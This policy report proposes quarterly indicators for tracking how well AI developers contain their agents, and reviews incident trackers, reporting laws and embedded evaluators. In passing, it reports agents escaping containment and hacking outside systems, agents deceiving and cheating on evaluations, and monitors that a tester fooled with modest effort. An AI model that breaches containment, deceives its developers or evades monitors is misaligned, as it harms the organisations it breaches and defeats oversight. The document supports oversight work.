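The five indicators below are a proposal based on the tests and incidents of 2026, not an existing standard. A higher figure is worse on all five. Each developer would publish its own figures, because an industry average could hide one badly protected laboratory.

| Indicator | Unit and denominator | Source | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gap | Doublings of the time horizon between the last model each safeguard passed a test against and the most capable agent in use; median across safeguards | Developer's test records and outside horizon estimates | Quarterly, and when a new model enters internal use |
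| Uncovered work | Percentage of all agent-hours with no monitor able to interrupt | Computing and monitoring logs | Quarterly |
| Exposure time | Median hours per failure, with detection and response also listed separately | Incident logs, checked by outsiders | Quarterly, with earlier quarters revised |
| Failure rate | Containment failures per million agent-hours, corrected for missed failures | Incident logs and planted tests | Quarterly |
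| Open cases | Percentage of listed dangerous capabilities in use without a safeguard that has passed its test | A public list kept by an outside body | Quarterly |

For the level gap, the developer should also publish the last model tested, the test date and the worst result for any safeguard. The median can look reassuring even if the only barrier around the riskiest evaluations is two years out of date.

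Agent-hours are a better denominator than runs because one run may last a minute and another a week. OpenAI already records a similar measure. At OpenAI's rate of about 46 agent-hours per researcher per day, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would pass a million agent-hours in 22 working days. The count has to include hours from training and evaluation.

In the numerator, a joint attack like the one on Hugging Face should count as one failure, with the number of agents published beside it. Severity should be recorded separately. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the Hugging Face attack at Level 2, along with Anthropic's first three incidents and an agent's failed attempt to trick an open-source maintainer in AISI's exercise. Because it gives all of these the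 same level, the scale is too coarse to show whether failures are becoming more serious.

### What existing trackers supply

The main public records of agent incidents depend on what companies choose to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public sources, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards and 3 in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more detail than its rivals, and a company that published nothing would add no cases to this group. Another 18 cases came from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions but listed only those it thought most interesting. The catalogue is good evidence of what agents sometimes do, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they do it.

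General incident databases are even looser about what counts as one incident. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, combines separate intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page attaches 34 reports to a single case, in which a group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Claude Code for spying. The people misusing the agent wanted it to do what it did, so that case doesn't belong in a count of containment failures.

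Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) comes closest to what is needed. Each event gets one permanent record, a supporting source and a code for whether a safeguard existed and held. Enkrypt sells AI security, and the registry covers only disclosed events, but its design is worth copying. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searches public material for incidents to reduce the dependence on companies. This can catch failures among ordinary users, but it is unlikely to reveal much about a closed research cluster.

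Two well-known indexes have a broader scope. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts give companies letter grades for their safety practices, based largely on published documents and survey answers. A grade can reveal that a company has no plan, but it can't show whether the company's monitors cover more agent-hours than last year. Stanford's AI Index surveys the whole field each year. Its 2025 edition used the AI Incident Database to report 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. Without a measure of how much people used AI in each year, readers can't tell whether the increase reflects more use, more reporting or more danger.

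Developers' own documents contain better data but make comparison difficult. According to CoSAI (2026), Anthropic's roadmap sets a January 2027 target of detecting "a large majority" of sophisticated cyberattacks that use Claude. Detection rates as different as 60 and 95 per cent could arguably both meet that target. The roadmap would be far more useful for tracking progress if it specified a detection rate and the test used to measure it.

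Anthropic also publishes risk reports. The February and August 2026 editions, parts of which METR reviewed, begin a half-yearly series. METR has started its own series too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the first round, a study of four companies' internal models, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October.

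METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. This is clearly right for measuring containment, because an agent can do harm without ever being released, as happened at Hugging Face. But the first report appeared in May, about two months after its assessment period ended. If agents' time horizon doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 40 per cent in those two months. Assessors therefore need to give the date of their evidence as well as the date of the report.

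### What the law could supply

A legal duty to report would reduce the advantage of staying silent if it covered the right incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that this duty begins only when a company places a model on the market. On that reading, the duty did not cover the research model that carried out most of the breach, because it was never placed on the market.

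This reading would leave out the agents that caused most of the trouble in 2026. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the attack, so the duty might still cover part of the incident. An indicator based only on European reports would still miss an unknown share of agent activity.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to disclose more about what happens internally. By default, large developers must send the state a summary every three months of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

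The weak point is the definition of an incident, which mostly requires death, injury or the kind of catastrophe the law is meant to prevent. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that stole a company's data without hurting anyone might not qualify. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, identifies a more general version of this problem for US lawmakers in serious failures in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

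A developer also often can't see the harm its agent has done. Anthropic's first three incidents affected three organisations, and none of those it had reached before its disclosure had noticed an intrusion. A reporting duty would work better if it began when an agent crossed a boundary, since the developer can find that in its own logs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois is set to require audits from 2028. Audits could be more useful for tracking the gap, because incident reports supply only the numerator of an incident rate. An auditor could check how many agent-hours a company ran and how many of those hours had a working monitor.

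US states have also used their existing powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told the company to preserve documents. These actions may reveal a great deal about one incident, but they won't produce a quarterly series. Better laws also wouldn't solve outside evaluators' lack of access to the models. Apollo Research (2026) warns that unless evaluators can see more of the models, they may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine the European, Californian and New York rules.

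### Investigators and embedded evaluators

After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it.

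To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough version would include ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

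The six-day investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this because the company had limited its scope. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who says the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in the same way. Fortune calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. An investigator with that power could also insist on seeing data from quarters that make a company look bad, which an investigator working at the company's invitation can't do.

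For now, outsiders depend on AI companies to invite them in. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

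Accenture is an awkward choice because of its business ties to Anthropic. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But it will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but a favourable report from it will persuade fewer people than one from an organisation with less business at stake. METR is better placed to be independent. In August it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, though it still needs the laboratories' permission to enter.

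OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord of September 29 and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this pilot will lead to the fuller access.

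Access of either kind could improve the indicators considerably, since an evaluator inside the company can compare a published figure with the logs. But the evaluators' own methods may not stay current. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so auditors should publish the level gap for their own tests too.

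### When better monitoring looks like worse containment

A company that improves its monitoring will find more failures, and a simple count will make it look more dangerous. Planted tests can correct for this. Testers stage a known number of harmless but realistic containment failures across the company's agent work without telling the monitoring team. If staff or monitors find 8 of 20, the catch rate is 40 per cent. The correction is then:

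estimated failures = failures found ÷ catch rate

Suppose a company finds 4 real failures in one period with a catch rate of 40 per cent, and 6 in a later period with a catch rate of 80 per cent. The number found has risen by half, but the estimated total has fallen from 10 to 7.5.

The correction depends on the quality of the planted failures. If testers use familiar tricks, the catch rate will be too high and the estimate too low. With 20 tests, the catch rate is also imprecise, since one more detection changes it by 5 percentage points. Outside testers have shown that this kind of testing is possible. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, although METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes made while planning.

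Late discoveries cause a different distortion by making early counts too low. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August or later, so any figures for the first quarter of 2026 published before then would not have included it. Even a careful public report can change. In early August IST counted 17 unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise, and the total is now 19. Whoever maintains the series should correct old quarters but leave the original values visible, so readers can see how much figures usually grow after publication.

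Published targets also give staff a reason to improve the figure instead of the containment. A company with 10 failures in 5 million agent-hours could halve its failure rate by adding 5 million hours of harmless work, such as summarizing documents. It could reduce its open cases by writing easier tests, or shorten its exposure time by declaring incidents over too soon. All of this would be harder if the company published the raw counts, separated risky work from routine work and let an outside body set the pass marks. It would still be possible, which is one reason to use several indicators.

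### A rule for four quarters

A company or its critics can find a trend in almost any set of figures if they choose the method afterwards. The rule therefore has to exist before the data. This one compares the last two quarters of a year with the first two:

- An indicator has **worsened** if both of the last two quarters are at least 10 per cent above both of the first two.
- It has **improved** if both are at least 10 per cent below both of the first two.
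- Any other pattern is **unclear**. If a company stops publishing a figure, that indicator counts as worsened, so that silence can't prevent a bad result.

The gap is widening if three or more indicators have worsened and no more than one has improved. It is narrowing if three or more have improved, none has worsened, and the company has published all five for every quarter. Otherwise the result is undetermined. The test for narrowing is stricter because a company could improve three easy indicators while a dangerous one got worse.

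The rule would sometimes report a change in the gap by chance. If an indicator has no real trend, the two highest of its four quarterly values are equally likely to fall in any of six pairs of quarters. Only one of those pairs is the last two quarters, so the indicator would seem to worsen at most one time in six and to improve at most one time in six. With five independent indicators, the rule would wrongly report a widening gap in about 3 per cent of years and a narrowing one in about 2 per cent. The real rates would be higher, because a single new model can move several indicators at once and each quarter's figures partly depend on the previous quarter's.

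In an invented example, one developer's agents worked 5, 8, 12 and 16 million hours in the four quarters of a year. The developer found 4, 6, 14 and 21 failures in those quarters, and its catch rate in planted tests was 40, 50, 70 and 80 per cent.

| Indicator | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gap, in doublings | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | Worsened |
| Uncovered work | 40% | 34% | 20% | 12% | Improved |
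| Exposure time, in hours | 30 | 52 | 41 | 26 | Unclear |
| Failure rate, corrected | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.64 | Unclear |
| Open cases | 30% | 33% | 40% | 46% | Worsened |

Two indicators have worsened and one has improved, so the result is undetermined. Without the correction, the failure rates would have been 0.80, 0.75, 1.17 and 1.31. That indicator would have worsened too, and the year would have counted as widening, largely because the developer had become better at finding its own failures.

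Even with an undetermined result, the developer can see where to start. Testing of its safeguards has fallen further behind its models, and a few weeks of retests might show that most of the safeguards still hold. If they all passed, the level gap would close, but the verdict would not become "narrowing" while the share of open cases kept rising.

A year is also a long time to wait before judging the trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, agents can complete tasks eight times as long by the end of the year. The rule is for judging a trend, so a single serious failure should still immediately stop the work and prompt an investigation.
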